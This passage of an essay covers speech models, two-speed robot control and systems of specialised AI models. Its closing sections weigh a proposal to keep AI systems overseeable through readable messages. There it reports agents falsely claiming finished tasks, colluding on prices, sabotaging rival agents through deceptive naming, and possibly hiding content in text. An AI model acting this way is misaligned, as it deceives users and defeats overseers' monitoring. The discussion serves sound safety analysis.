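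The text token is the most interesting part for the question of language. Défossez and colleagues also tested a version of Moshi without it, which produced speech from audio tokens alone. They compared both versions with Helium, the text model they built Moshi from, on three sets of general-knowledge questions.

| Model | Web Questions | Llama Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi without inner text | 9.2% | 21.0% | 7.3% |
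| Moshi with inner text | 26.6% | 62.3% | 22.8% |
| Helium, answering in text | 32.3% | 75.0% | 56.4% |

Adding one token per frame nearly tripled the number of correct answers. Moshi was also trained on batches of pure text, but these explain little of the gain, because a version trained without them still got 61.3 per cent on the Llama Questions.

Each word of the inner text appears at about the moment Moshi says it, so Moshi can't use the text to work anything out in advance, as it could with a chain of thought. A more plausible explanation for the benefit is that Helium had learned its facts from 2.1 trillion tokens of text, and producing text tokens is the easiest way for the network to use them. If so, the result shows how much Moshi depends on having learned from language. A model that had learned its facts from sound might not need an inner text, so the result doesn't show that speech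 always requires one.

Fitting text to the rhythm of speech also has a drawback. Spoken English needs only three or four text tokens a second, so about 65 per cent of Moshi's text tokens are padding, scattered between the words. *FLM-Audio* (2025) argues that this damages the language ability the model started with, and points to Moshi's weakness at following instructions. FLM-Audio instead writes each sentence without gaps and then waits for the speech to finish. At Moshi's frame rate, a sentence of ten tokens would take 0.8 seconds to write and about three seconds to say.

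### Fast talkers with slow thinkers

The leading voice systems of 2026 divide the work much as the car does. In Thinking Machines' system, an "interaction model" takes in 200 milliseconds of sound and video, produces 200 milliseconds of output, and repeats. When a question needs more thought, it sends the whole conversation to a background model, which reasons and uses tools while the first model keeps talking. Thinking Machines compared its system with voice models from OpenAI and Google, each set to reason either a little or a lot before speaking.

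| System | Delay before replying | Handling overlapping speech (out of 100) | Spoken reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TML-Interaction-Small | 0.40 s | 77.8 | 75.7% alone, 96.5% with background model |
| GPT-Realtime-2.0, little reasoning | 1.18 s | 46.8 | 71.8% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.0, much reasoning | 1.63 s | 47.8 | 96.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, little reasoning | 0.57 s | 54.3 | 71.3% |
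| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, much reasoning | 0.94 s | 45.5 | 96.6% |

The OpenAI and Google models gain about 25 points on the reasoning questions when they think first, but they start speaking later. The divided system gets nearly the same score and still starts speaking quickly. However, the 0.40 seconds is the time until it starts to speak, not until it has the answer. If asked a hard question, it may quickly say "let me check" and then take as long as the other models to answer.

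*An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) describes four situations in the overlap test: the user interrupts, the user murmurs something like "mhm", a third person speaks to the user, or there is other speech in the background. A good system stops for an interruption and keeps talking through the other three. Thinking Machines' model did far better on this test than the other models, which extra reasoning didn't consistently help.

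Perceiving continuously also makes new tasks possible. If someone asks a turn-based voice assistant to count push-ups, it may agree and then stay silent, because it responds only when the person speaks. The interaction model can speak when something changes on camera. But the need to respond quickly limits its size. It uses 12 billion of its 276 billion parameters at a time, and Thinking Machines says its larger models are still too slow for live conversation.

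OpenAI made a similar division in GPT-Live, which it released to ChatGPT users in July 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes a full-duplex model that decides many times a second whether to speak, listen, pause, interrupt or call a tool, and hands harder questions to a text model. Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) reports that executives acknowledged the earlier voice models' limited ability had been a problem for users. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full-Duplex-Bench, which tests pauses, interruptions and turn-taking. Paired with GPT-6 Astra, it also ranked first on Tau3, which tests customer-service tasks done by voice.

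OpenAI's engineers had to worry more about the slowest moments than the average ones, because listeners can notice one late piece of audio even if the others are on time. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, report that 95 per cent of audio frames now arrive within a delay that only half met in the previous system. Routine maintenance also has to happen during the conversation. When a call gets too long for the model's input, the program prepares a second copy of the model with a shortened record of the call while the first keeps talking, then switches to the second.

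Uberti and Malkani describe this design as separating "talking" from "thinking". The split resembles Fedorenko and colleagues' account of the brain, in which the language network mainly communicates thoughts from elsewhere, except that the thinking half of GPT-Live is itself a language model that reasons by writing and sends its results back as text. Real-time speech has therefore taken written reasoning out of the moment-to-moment conversation, but the system still uses it.

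### Knowing when someone has finished

An assistant can reply too quickly. If someone says "I'd like a table for..." and pauses, an assistant that answers after 200 milliseconds will cut them off.

*Full-duplex Spoken Language Modeling with Discrete Diffusion* (2026) shows how much the timing of a model's replies depends on training. Adding recordings of fast-paced telephone conversations made the model reply sooner but handle pauses less well. Without those recordings, it waited until the meaning of the words suggested that the speaker had finished. Understanding language may therefore help a system time its replies.

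However, a system can follow turn-taking fairly well from sound alone. *TurnBench* (2026) compared 14 systems, some of which used the meaning of the words. The strongest was a specialised model that predicts from the sound of a conversation who will speak next. It caught 84.5 per cent of the ends of turns, with a median delay of 368 milliseconds, and 94.5 per cent of interruptions, with a median delay of 994 milliseconds. These percentages don't count false alarms, so a program that always reported the end of a turn would score 100 per cent on catching them.

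It also isn't settled whether listening and talking should share one network. Thinking Machines argues that hand-built turn-taking parts will fall behind as models grow. But *HiThink Turn* (2026) describes an old-style chain of programs with a better turn-taking module. This system got the highest overall score in the paper's comparison and replied after 0.625 seconds on average. When a user interrupts, the module acts once the user's intention is clear, without waiting for the interruption to end. In one test this cut the average time to a decision from 3.4 to 1.3 seconds and raised the success rate from 89 to 98 per cent.

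### Two speeds in one robot

A robot must react faster when using its hands than when speaking. If a glass starts to slip, a 200-millisecond delay may be too long. Large vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, can recognize a glass but run too slowly to control fingers. Small motor networks are fast but encode little knowledge beyond their training tasks.

The American company Figure combined the two in 2025. In Figure's *Helix*, the parts work as follows:

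1. A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters receives a camera image, the position of the robot's wrists and fingers, and an instruction in words. Seven to nine times a second, it condenses what matters for the task into a single vector and stores it in shared memory.
2. A motor network with 80 million parameters reads the latest vector along with its own, newer camera image. It sends out new targets for the fingers, wrists, torso and head 200 times a second.

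Neither network waits for the other. If the large one runs eight times a second, it replaces the vector every 125 milliseconds, and the small motor network issues 25 sets of commands in that time. The vector is always slightly out of date. Figure built the same delay into the motor network's training, so it learned to combine an old goal with a current view of the scene.

Figure trained both networks together to reproduce recorded movements, adjusting the large network according to how well the small one reproduced them. The numbers in the vector got their meaning from this training, and nobody chose it in advance. Coconut's latent steps got their content in much the same way.

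Helix still relies on language in other roles. Its large network had learned from internet data before Figure adapted it, and people tell the robot what to do in words. For each clip in the robot data, a model generated an instruction that someone might have given. When told to "pick up the desert item", the robot chose a toy cactus. Figure trained Helix on only about 500 hours of robot recordings, so it almost certainly learned to link cactuses with deserts from the internet data.

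The output contains no language, but by a rough count, more than three-quarters of the computation takes place in the slow network, which processes words. If each run uses every parameter once, the slow network uses 7 billion × 8 = 56 billion parameters a second and the fast one uses 80 million × 200 = 16 billion.

Helix shows that two parts of a capable robot can communicate without words, but not that words would have been worse, because Figure didn't report a version that used them. A model that writes 50 tokens a second could produce about six in 125 milliseconds, enough for "lift the cup gently", but not even one in the 5 milliseconds between motor commands.

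### From a dishwasher to thirty homes

The design has since become common. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) also pairs a vision-language model with a separate network for movement. In 2026, Figure added a third layer, a network with 10 million parameters that runs 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced (*Introducing Helix 02*). The middle layer now controls the whole body and also uses touch sensors in the fingertips.

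The balancing network learned in simulation by imitating more than 1,000 hours of human movement, and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Its inputs and outputs contained no language. With all three layers, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a four-minute sequence of 61 actions, closing a drawer with its hip when its hands were full. The demonstration is impressive, but we can't tell from one successful run how often the robot fails.

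Figure's next model, Helix 2.5, provides better evidence. In September 2026, the company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had robots running the model tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds without any training in those homes. IT之家's *人形机器人可“自主做家务”，Figure发布Helix 2.5模型* (2026) reports that initial training on Index, a large dataset of human behaviour, raised the success rate from 8 to 56 per cent. The architecture and the task-specific data stayed the same, so most of the improvement must have come from learning how people behave, not from better reasoning in words.

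The other 44 per cent of attempts failed, and the robots were slow. One took more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). The article also reports that a robot missed an object on its first grasp and tried again from another angle. A motor network that only played back a fixed sequence of movements couldn't have adjusted like this.

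### Robots that write before they move

In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind took the opposite approach to Figure's. The planner and the action model, which controls the robot's movements, communicate in words, and the action model also generates text for its own use. If someone asks the robot to pack a suitcase for London, the planner looks up the weather forecast and sends an instruction such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The action model splits this into steps that each take a few seconds, and may then describe individual movements, such as moving the gripper to the left, before it produces motor commands.

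DeepMind tested the action model on real robots with its written thoughts switched on and off. On tasks with several steps, such as sorting clothes by colour, the robots completed more of the task when the model wrote its thoughts first, a "sizable improvement". According to DeepMind, it is hard to turn "sort the clothes" directly into joint movements, and writing splits the problem into two easier steps. The model first turns the instruction into a simple motion, such as "move the gripper left", and then turns that into joint movements.

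The explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of words, because writing also gives the model more forward passes. A better control would be a version of the robot model that thinks in meaningless placeholder tokens, or in vectors like Helix's.

Writing the next step in words also let people read what the robot was about to do, which would be hard with a vector. In one example, the written step changed from picking up a tennis ball to putting it in a bag, which showed that the model had registered the successful grasp.

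The same text describes the left arm moving "slightly backward, slightly left, slightly up" but gives no distances, forces or speeds. The network has to supply those from the camera image and its training, so even this robot can't plan a movement completely in language.

Timing explains much of the difference between the two designs. At 50 tokens a second, a thought of 20 tokens takes 0.4 seconds. A robot can pause that long between two steps of sorting the laundry, but not while a glass is slipping through its fingers. Each design may therefore suit different parts of the same task, but nobody has yet compared words and vectors at the same point in the same robot.

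## Joining specialised models into one system

Figure trained Helix's two networks together, so no other network can use the vector that passes between them. Engineers can also join models that different companies trained for different purposes. To make a short film, for example, someone could have a language model write the script, a speech model read it aloud and an image model draw the pictures. A system of specialised models here means a set of separately trained models that are good at different things and exchange information through an interface, which is a shared channel and format. In an AGI built this way, language might be one speciality among many or the channel that connects the others.

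Despite its name, a mixture-of-experts network is a single model rather than several specialised models joined together. A small part of it, the router, picks a few groups of parameters, called "experts", to process each token. DeepSeek's larger model has this design, which is why it uses only a small share of its parameters on each token. Developers train the router and the experts together, and an expert needn't match any subject that people would recognise. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) points out that the experts also share a single space of representations, so they are parts of one model. The grammar and reasoning neurons that Han and colleagues found are also parts of one model.

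Copies of one model aren't specialists, because they all have the same abilities, even when developers tell one to write code and another to look for mistakes. The agents that translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, for example, worked on different theorems, but any of them could have done another's job.

### From a society of mind to AI services

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave the idea its best-known early form in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, where he argued that a mind consists of many small processes, none of which is intelligent by itself. When a child builds a tower of blocks, one process starts the tower, another adds blocks and another determines when to stop. Adding a block requires further processes to find it, pick it up and put it in place. These processes are far simpler than a speech model, but the argument that a system can have abilities its parts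 lack applies to larger parts too.

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 as a theory of consciousness, describes how such parts share information. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) compares the workspace to a small lit stage. Specialised processes work in parallel in the dark and compete to put something on the stage, and the whole audience sees whatever wins. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) applies this to an experiment in which people who are counting the passes in a ball game fail to notice a gorilla. Their visual system may well process the gorilla, but that information loses the competition, so it never reaches the processes they use to report what they saw.

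A film-making system could use the same mechanism. If the speech model detects that the narration is four seconds too long, it submits a message to the workspace. Once the workspace selects that message over the others, every other model receives it, so the script model can cut a sentence or the image model can hold a shot for longer. *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs* (2026) contrasts this with a "blackboard", a shared memory that agents have to check for themselves. With a blackboard, the image model might finish drawing before it checks the memory and receives the message.

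Programmers have tried to build workspaces since the 1990s. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) traces this work from Baars through LIDA, a program in which small pieces of code compete for attention, to recent agents based on language models. Other systems use a single neural network in which different positions compete to write to a shared memory that all of them can read.

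It is harder to make a network rely on its workspace than to give it one. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) describes a small four-module system built to test this. Two modules hold different kinds of record, and the other two have no memory and only compete for the workspace. Suppose one module stores the fact that Ann has the key and another stores the fact that Ann is in the kitchen. To work out where the key is, the system must combine the two facts, and information can pass between the modules only through the workspace. When the designers relaxed these restrictions, the trained model could bypass the broadcast, much as Coconut could solve the chain puzzles without its latent steps.

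In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler describes general intelligence as a property of a large collection of AI services, such as translation or engineering design, rather than of a single mind. He calls this collection Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). It can cover new tasks because one of its services develops new services. If nobody had a model for reading a rare script, the development service would build one. EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018) records Drexler's summary that the C in CAIS "does the work of the G in AGI". In this picture, the system can produce an agent with goals but does not need to be one itself. Drexler later proposed "open agencies" for important tasks in *The Open Agency Model*, in which people give guidance and delegate planning and implementation to AI systems.

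An AGI built from specialised models would be a single entity only in the way that a company is. Microsoft can write software, run data centres and fight lawsuits, although no employee can do all three. Chatbots already have a little of this structure, since ordinary code handles all of the neural network's inputs and outputs.

One of the more specific forecasts is that about five types of neural network block, a few dozen classical algorithms and one or two dozen tools, such as a physics simulator and a theorem prover, would be enough. The reasoning is that every type of component has a weakness that another can cover. Transformers, for example, are good at working with whatever is in their input, while some other networks are better at retaining information for a long time. The numbers are guesses, but DeepSeek's proof-writing system already follows the general pattern by combining a transformer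 with a search tool and a proof checker. LeCun's six-module design also divides up the work, though by function rather than by subject.

### One film, three interfaces

A system of specialised models can do only what the interfaces between them allow. Suppose a one-minute film tells how a climber called Ana turned back just below a summit.

The simplest interface is sentences. The script model writes "Ana looks up at the summit, then turns back", and the other models work from that. The sentence doesn't specify whether the speech model should make the narrator sound relieved or ashamed. It also doesn't specify Ana's face, so two shots may show two different women. A longer description would help, but no description fully determines a face. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, explain this by comparing language to a codebook, a table that the speaker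 and the listener share. A word is an index into the table, and the listener supplies the content. The tables differ even between people. In a study they cite, common nouns such as "penguin" had between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings among 100 people.

Code is more exact. A shot list written as code could set shot 3 to run from 12.4 to 15.1 seconds and Ana's jacket to the colour value B22222, and a program could check that no two shots overlap. But code can convey only what somebody thought to define. The designers could add a field that rates relief from 0 to 1, but it would be useless unless the speech model and the image model had learned the same scale.

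With shared vectors, the image model could pass on the numbers it computed for Ana's face, so the next shot would show the same woman. The speech model could pass on a catch in the narrator's voice that nobody has a word for. But the director couldn't read the message or change "ashamed" to "relieved" by editing it.

| Interface | What it passes on well | What it loses | If someone replaces the speech model |
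|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | The story and the general mood | Faces, exact timing, tone of voice | The other models need no change |
| Code | Times, colours, positions | Anything that has no field | No change, if the new model uses the same format |
| Shared vectors | Likeness, tone, details without names | People's ability to read and edit the message | Engineers have to train the connection again |

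Most systems have used sentences to pass information between models. A well-known early example is Socratic Models, which researchers at Google published in 2022. It joined existing vision, audio and language models without further training by having them exchange text. A vision model might list the places and objects in a video, and a language model would use the list to answer questions about the video. The method was flexible and took little compute to set up, but the language model couldn't answer a question about anything missing from the list.

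A system can also use more than one interface. *HyLaT* (2026), for example, combines text and vectors in the same exchange. For the film, it would make sense to use sentences for the story, code for the timing and vectors for Ana's face.

### A language model with a chess engine

The clearest comparison of words and vectors as ways for different kinds of model to communicate comes from chess. In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent*, Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026) joined a language model with 14 billion parameters to Lc0, a neural-network chess engine. The engine plays far better than the language model but can't explain anything. The tasks needed the abilities of both models, and included writing commentary on a game and ranking chess puzzles by how interesting people found them.

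They trained two versions by the same method. In both, the language model could query the engine about any position and receive a short text listing the best moves, with a probability and a value for each. One version also received 32 vectors, which a small added network computed from the 1,024 numbers in the engine's second-to-last layer. They also trained a model with no engine, and one whose 32 vectors came from a network that only described the board.

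| What the language model received | People's moves predicted | Puzzle difficulty | Puzzle interest | Commentary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from an engine | 34% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Vectors describing the board | 39% | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| The engine's text | 45% | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| The engine's text and vectors | 53% | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

The puzzle scores are rank correlations, so 1 would mean a perfect ranking and 0 a useless one. A language model graded the commentary.

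The engine's vectors improved every score, and raised the ability to judge puzzle interest from almost none to fairly good. The gain came from the engine's analysis, because the same number of vectors describing the board helped much less. Twelve skilled players compared the commentaries and preferred the version with vectors in 72 per cent of 180 judgements. They saw a larger difference in insight than in accuracy, which fits the idea that text can easily convey who is winning but not everything that makes a position difficult.

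The interface also changed how the language model used the engine. With text alone, it mostly adopted the engine's first suggestion, whatever the task. With vectors, it often prepared commentary by trying a hypothetical move and querying the engine about the resulting position. It also made fewer requests, 1.9 per question instead of 2.9. Each request took 182 tokens instead of 150, but the total per question still fell from about 435 tokens to 346.

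Harini and colleagues conclude that putting the engine's knowledge into words is a structural bottleneck. The results don't fully support this, because the text covered only the best moves while the vectors came from the engine's whole assessment of the position. Part of the gap may therefore exist because the text contained less information. A better control would give the language model a long text listing every legal move and the likely replies.

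More text doesn't always help, though. *The Latent Bridge* (2026) describes a slow model that advises a fast one in video games such as *Ms. Pac-Man*, where vectors again did better than text. The fast model played worse when it received the last two or three text messages instead of one, because the older messages described a situation that no longer existed. More vectors didn't reliably help either. Systems trained and run with 4, 8 and 16 vectors scored 296, 628 and 259, so the channel's capacity doesn't explain the results. Vectors may have worked better because training could adjust them to suit the fast model.

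### Language models that share hidden states

Language models could also gain from exchanging vectors, even though they can easily exchange words. Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, say that agents in every deployed system of language models communicate in text, because it is the only representation that all models share. The text leaves out most of what the sender has computed, so the receiver has to compute it again from the words.

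Researchers tested an alternative with two copies of a small model. One copy read a passage containing the answer to a question. The other read the same passage with the answer blanked out and then had to answer the question. The first copy passed the second its cache, the internal numbers it had stored while reading.

- With nothing from the sender, the receiver got 18 per cent of the answers right.
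- With the sender's cache added to its own, it got 55.5 per cent.
- After brief training in how to use the extra cache, it got 69.5 per cent.
- When it read the complete passage itself, it got 66.5 per cent, which is statistically the same.

So one model can use what another has read without the two exchanging words. However, the sender's numbers had to supplement the receiver's own stored numbers. When the researchers replaced the receiver's numbers with substitutes, no method did clearly better than giving the receiver no help, even when the substitutes closely resembled the originals.

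The method also failed between different models. When the sender came from another model family, the receiver never got more than 8 per cent right, no better than when that sender had read the passage without the answer. The sender's cache had to be almost identical to the receiver's. On a scale where 1 means two sets of numbers point in exactly the same direction, sharing worked at 0.9994 and had stopped working by 0.9933. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) notes that copies of one model can share caches directly, while different models generally need a learned translation. This seriously limits the method's use with specialists, which are usually different models.

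The number of translators also grows quickly as models are added. If each of 10 models needs a separate translator for each of the others, engineers have to train 10 × 9 = 90. If all the models write to and read from one shared format, 20 are enough, one in each direction for every model. A global workspace could provide such a format, and *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* mentions a 2025 attempt to train one between a vision network and a language network. Human language is already a shared format that most models can use.

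The passage test shows that hidden states can carry a message, but not that they are better than words. The answers were at most four words long, so the sender could have written them down. Deng and colleagues also cite a controlled study in which a hidden channel matched text but never beat it. A system may also seem to communicate through hidden states when it doesn't. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) argues that the proper test is to swap the message for one about a different problem. If the receiver does equally well, the content of the message made no difference. Deng and colleagues ran this kind of control, and the benefit disappeared when the cache came from the wrong passage.

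The case for connecting models through vectors is therefore strongest when one of them, such as a chess engine, can't express in words what it has computed. Even then, engineers need access to the internals of both models, so they couldn't connect a chess engine this way to a model that a company rents out only through a text interface.

### One general model or many specialists

How far a machine should separate language from reasoning is still an open question, according to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on a 2025 workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers. The wider choice between one general model and many specialists depends on what a model gains by learning everything together.

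Joint training lets knowledge about one thing improve performance on another, as when Helix recognised a toy cactus as "the desert item". A model trained on complete films could learn how a narrator's pauses relate to the pictures. Separate speech and image models would each be trained on only one of the two, so someone would have to design an interface that conveyed the connection.

The history of AI is a second reason to favour general models. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research, including work on chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, and general methods that could use more computing power repeatedly overtook those programs. Deciding in advance that speech and images belong in separate modules also builds in human understanding,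 so an AGI designed this way could be overtaken too.

Sutton's "bitter lesson" is still compatible with some specialised systems. His two general methods were search and learning, and strong chess engines use both, though they are specialised. A system in which training determines what each model does also fits the lesson better than one in which a person decides.

Specialised models have more data to train on. Scripts, recordings of speech and pictures each exist in huge quantities, while films with a matching script are much rarer. Specialised models can also be small. The chess engine in Harini and colleagues' system has 240 million parameters, less than a fiftieth of the language model's 14 billion, but plays chess far better. Small networks are also fast, which is why Helix uses one for its movements. If a better speech model comes out, a film-maker can replace the old one without retraining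 the other models, at least if the models communicate in sentences.

Current evidence favours general models for some tasks and specialised ones for others. The strongest mathematical results of 2026 came from general models. OpenAI and Anthropic used many copies of one model on Navier–Stokes and Fermat, and the main specialised part was the proof checker, Lean. Developers have split off a small, fast network where a system has to respond within a deadline, as in conversation or controlling a robot's hand.

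In chess, the combination did better than either kind of model alone. Developers had trained specialist networks on tens of millions of games to predict the moves people make. Harini and colleagues' system was about as good as these networks on familiar kinds of game. It beat the best of them by a wide margin on kinds missing from their training, such as games between grandmasters or between players of very unequal strength. General knowledge seems to have helped where the specialist networks lacked data.

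Commercial systems that combine several models have also done well. The Japanese company Sakana AI sells one called Fugu, which sends each request to one or more models from a pool. Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026) reports that the stronger version scored 48.3 on a test of reading charts, where Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 29.5 and Opus 5 scored 27.3. The stronger version came first or joint first on five of eight tests, although its pool didn't include Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra. The cheaper version's output costs 40 to 60 per cent less than that of three comparable single models.

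Combining models can help only if they fail on different problems. Suppose two models each solve 60 out of 100 problems, and 40 of these are the same. A coordinator that always picked the right model would solve 80. If it picked the right model for only three-quarters of the 40 problems that just one model can solve, it would solve 40 + 30 = 70. If both models solved the same 60 problems, no coordinator could improve on 60.

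Fugu's results mainly show that several general models can be better than one. They are weaker evidence for combining specialists, because the models in Fugu's pool are mostly general language models with different strengths. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) gives examples from competitive programming, where Gemini 3.1 Pro can be particularly good at implementing known algorithms and GPT models often excel at combining several ideas. A general model with a slight advantage in planning isn't a specialist in the sense that a chess engine is.

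Combining models does not always improve performance. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* cites a 2025 analysis of more than 1,600 records of language models working together, which found that the gain over a single model was often minimal. One of the three main types of failure was agents working at cross purposes.

### A language model as coordinator

A system of specialised models needs a component that assigns tasks to each model, and developers usually use a language model for this. It can interpret a request in ordinary words, and it has at least a little knowledge of most subjects.

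A coordinator can give its instructions in text. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter coordinator trained by reinforcement learning to write instructions for much stronger models and to decide which of them should receive each other's output. The combined system did better on difficult programming and science questions than any of those models alone.

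A coordinator can also choose workers without writing them instructions. The faster version of Fugu reads the request, computes a hidden state and turns it into a score for each worker, without generating any tokens. To train it, Sakana had every worker try each problem several times. It divided each worker's average success rate by a constant and applied softmax to get the probability with which the coordinator should choose that worker. If three workers succeed 90, 60 and 30 per cent of the time and the constant is 0.3, the probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 per cent. A smaller constant would favour the best worker more strongly. Sakana then refined the coordinator on complete programming tasks, where a worker that reasons well may still be unreliable at editing files.

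Coordinators can be very small. *TRINITY* (2025), the research behind Fugu, used a language model with 0.6 billion parameters and an added layer of 10,000 parameters to direct much larger models. The combined system beat single models and other combinations on four sets of problems. However, the larger models could write at most 4,096 tokens and used little reasoning, so the result may not hold for models that reason at length.

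A good coordinator can also save money by calling an expensive model less often. The one in *ToolOrchestra* (2025) called GPT-5 in about 40 per cent of steps and used cheaper models or tools for the rest, yet the system did better than an agent that used a large model at every step. *Maestro* (2026) uses no large models. Its coordinator has 4 billion parameters and at each step calls one of five experts, each with at most 9 billion parameters.

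In systems like these, language could be a tiny part of the work. Suppose a coordinator with 7 billion parameters writes 500 tokens to set up a physics simulation. At about two operations per parameter for each token, this takes

7 × 10⁹ × 2 × 500 = 7 × 10¹² operations.

If the simulation takes 10¹⁸ operations, the coordinator does about 0.0007 per cent of the computing, but the simulation wouldn't run without it. In the film about Ana, the narration is similarly small compared with the video. It might be 150 words long, or about 400 bytes when stored as tokens, while a minute of uncompressed high-definition video takes up about 9 gigabytes. Yet changing "turns back" to "climbs on" in the narration would change many of the pictures.

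The share of computing can mislead in the opposite direction too. In Harini and colleagues' system, most of the chess knowledge came from the engine, but the language model did nearly all the computing. The language model ran for every token, while the much smaller engine ran about twice per question.

Most existing coordinators direct other language models, so these systems still do most of their processing in language. That share would become small only if the coordinators mainly directed simulators, image generators, motor networks and other programs that don't use words.

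Such a system might still need a general model at its centre. If someone asks why the bees in a valley are dying, something has to decide whether to consult a chemistry model or a climate model, and notice when their answers conflict. A coordinator that could do this for any problem would already have much of the ability people expect of an AGI, and the specialised models would be its tools. Otherwise, it would fail on unfamiliar problems, where general intelligence matters most. Drexler's service for developing new services would face the same difficulty, because it would have to understand what was missing.

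The success of very small coordinators is only weak evidence against this objection. TRINITY's workers are general models that can make sense of a question by themselves, so choosing between them takes much less understanding than dividing a problem among narrow tools. The Conductor can adapt to new workers, but that is also easier than adapting to a new kind of problem. A stricter test would give a small coordinator only narrow tools, such as a chess engine and a physics simulator, and problems unlike any in its training.

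## Whether the whole can be easier to understand than its parts

People can read a coordinator's instructions to a specialist if they are written in sentences, but not if they are a vector like Helix's. A system of many models might therefore be easier to understand than any one of the models in it. Peter Hroššo based a proposal on this idea, which he presented as a rough sketch. It would ban language models larger than any that existed at the time, because bigger ones might pursue hidden aims that nobody knows how to detect. Developers would instead build specialists of about human level and have them communicate in natural language. Together the specialists might be superhuman, but people could read and alter their messages. The size limit would be lowered if developers learned to get more ability from each parameter, and could be raised if researchers got better at reading models' internals.

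Drexler's designs also divide work among many services, but Hroššo's relies much more on the words that pass between them. It needs five things to be true:

1. The messages carry the information that matters.
2. The messages mean what they appear to mean.
3. No single model is capable enough to be dangerous alone.
4. Training doesn't make the messages harder to read.
5. People can keep up with the volume.

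Hroššo argues for some of these and assumes the others.

### What the messages leave out

A message can be honest and clear and still omit what matters. Suppose a customer ordered one of two connectors and the warehouse sent one of them. One agent knows which was ordered, and another knows which arrived. If each reports the probability that the two match, both will write "50 per cent" and neither will learn anything. A person reading the messages would understand both and still not know whether the order was right. If one agent names its connector instead, the other can tell whether they match. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) uses a case like this to distinguish three failures: a message may leave out essential information, an agent may never send it, or the receiver may use it badly.

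Such failures are common in practice. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision such as whom to hire. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, but individual agents also held facts that should have changed the decision. Groups running the Claude model Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups running other Claude models only 17 to 36 per cent. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. A transcript in which four agents agree may therefore omit the fact that should have changed their minds.

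Agents can also coordinate without sending messages. Anthropic had between three and eight agents set prices for the same goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and anyone reading the channel would have caught them. Without a channel, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. Overseers therefore have to watch what the agents do as well as what they write to each other.

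Hroššo's general reply is that understanding the messages even superficially would be a major improvement on understanding almost nothing of a model's parameters. That is right if the alternative is a model that writes only its answers. But a single model that writes out its reasoning also leaves text to read, often much more of it, so dividing the system up helps less than it first appears to.

### Plain words that mislead

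A readable message can be false. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025) cites research in which agents reported that they had finished a task when no program had run. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested agents that each worked for a different user but shared something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. Some agents made unsupported claims about other people. In all four test environments, the group did worse than a single agent serving everyone.

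One remedy in the food-order test stopped agents from placing an order until they had read their messages. This rescued more failed orders than simply rerunning them. So a log of sensible messages doesn't show that the agents receiving them took them into account.

Agents with conflicting instructions can deliberately mislead each other. Anthropic told three agents to convert the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. They soon began to sabotage one another. One planned to have its version identify itself as a rival's version, and another chose a harmless-sounding name for a program that shut down its competitors. In the excerpts Anthropic published, the agents state both plans in plain English. Anyone who could read the agents' private text would have caught the deception, but someone who saw only the signals between them might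 not have.

Reading each specialist's reasoning too would help, but there would be far more text to read, and reasoning text has its own weaknesses. For example, Astra could follow arbitrary rules about what to write in its chain of thought, at least on easier problems.

Models might also conceal messages inside ordinary-looking text. Hroššo answers that the hidden content would have to be small beside the visible message, so it would carry much less information than the connections inside a large model. That is probably true, but the total could still be large. If a system writes 400 million tokens a day and 1 per cent of them are hidden content, that content would fill about 30 books a day. Hroššo also suggests watching for a model that turns harmful after receiving a harmless-looking message, but the harm may have begun by then.

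### Capping the parts

Hroššo's main argument for specialists is that a model trained on fewer subjects will develop fewer unexpected abilities. A computer science specialist might work out how to communicate secretly, but it would struggle to pass this on to specialists in biology or chemistry. The biology specialist might be able to design a weapon, but couldn't use it against people without secure communication and help from the others.

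Size is a poor guide to what a model can do, though, as Harini and colleagues' small chess engine shows. Commenters on the proposal also asked what would count as a language model, since a developer could change the architecture slightly and claim the cap didn't apply.

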